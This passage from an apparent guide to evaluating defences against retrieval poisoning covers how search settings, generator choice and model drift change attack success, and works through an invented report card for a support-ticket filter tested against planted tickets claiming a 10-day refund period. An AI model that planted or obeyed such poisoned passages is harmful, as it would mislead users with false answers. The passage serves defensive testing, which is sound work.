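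A defence is also worth retesting after a change to faster search settings. Large collections often use an approximate search that checks only part of the index. At the fastest setting Mohanty and colleagues tried, it found only 72% of the passages a full search would return. With fewer genuine passages in the results, a single planted one counted for about 26% instead of 20%, enough to exceed the limit on Natural Questions.

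How well a defence works can depend even more on the generator. Without a defence, Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 82% of questions from Natural Questions with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 69% with GPT-5.2. Astute RAG lowered the rate by 21 points with DeepSeek-V3.2, to 61%, and by 58 points with GPT-5.2, to 11%.

A rented model may also change without the customer doing anything. Wang and colleagues left Gemini 3 Flash out of a later comparison because the version available by then often ran out of space before finishing its answers, even with the same prompts and limits as before. The customer could run a small fixed set of questions every week and repeat the full test if the results shift.

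### A report card for an invented filter

Suppose the support company tests its new ticket filter on 1,000 refund questions. The planted tickets give the refund period as 10 days instead of 30. An engineer who knows how the filter works provides a separate set of tickets.

| Measure | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Planted ticket reaches the context (exposure) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
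| Model gives ten days, once exposed (compliance) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Attack succeeds, all questions | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Failures prevented and introduced | Not applicable | 145 prevented, 5 introduced |
| Model gives ten days, no planted tickets | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Correct answers, no planted tickets | 900 of 1,000 | 870 of 1,000 (35 lost, 5 gained) |
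| Success of the engineer's adapted tickets | 18% | 13% |

The card should also give the date of the collection, the versions of the embedding model and generator, the number of planted tickets per question, and who checked the answers.

The net reduction is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 16 if the questions are independent. Against an attacker who picks the better set of tickets each time, the reduction is 7 percentage points, from 20% to 13%. The company also has to decide whether that reduction is worth 30 fewer correct answers per 1,000 clean questions.

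The compliance rate rose from 50% to 60%, but the two rates were measured on different sets of questions, so the rise doesn't show that the filter made the model easier to fool. The filter removed the planted ticket from 300 contexts and left it in 100, and the tickets it left may have been the more convincing ones. A clumsy false claim could be easier for both the filter and the model to reject.

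The tester can check by looking up the same 100 questions in the run with the filter off. If the attack succeeded on 57 of them, then seven of the ten points come from which tickets survived the filter and only three from a change in the model's answers, a difference small enough to be chance. Selection can also have the opposite effect, as in the LLMail-Inject challenge, where emails that got past the detectors were less likely to make the model act.

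If the attack had succeeded on only 40 of those 100 questions with the filter off, the rise to 60 with it on would need another explanation. The tester should then compare the saved contexts to see whether the filter had removed the genuine refund page and left the planted ticket.
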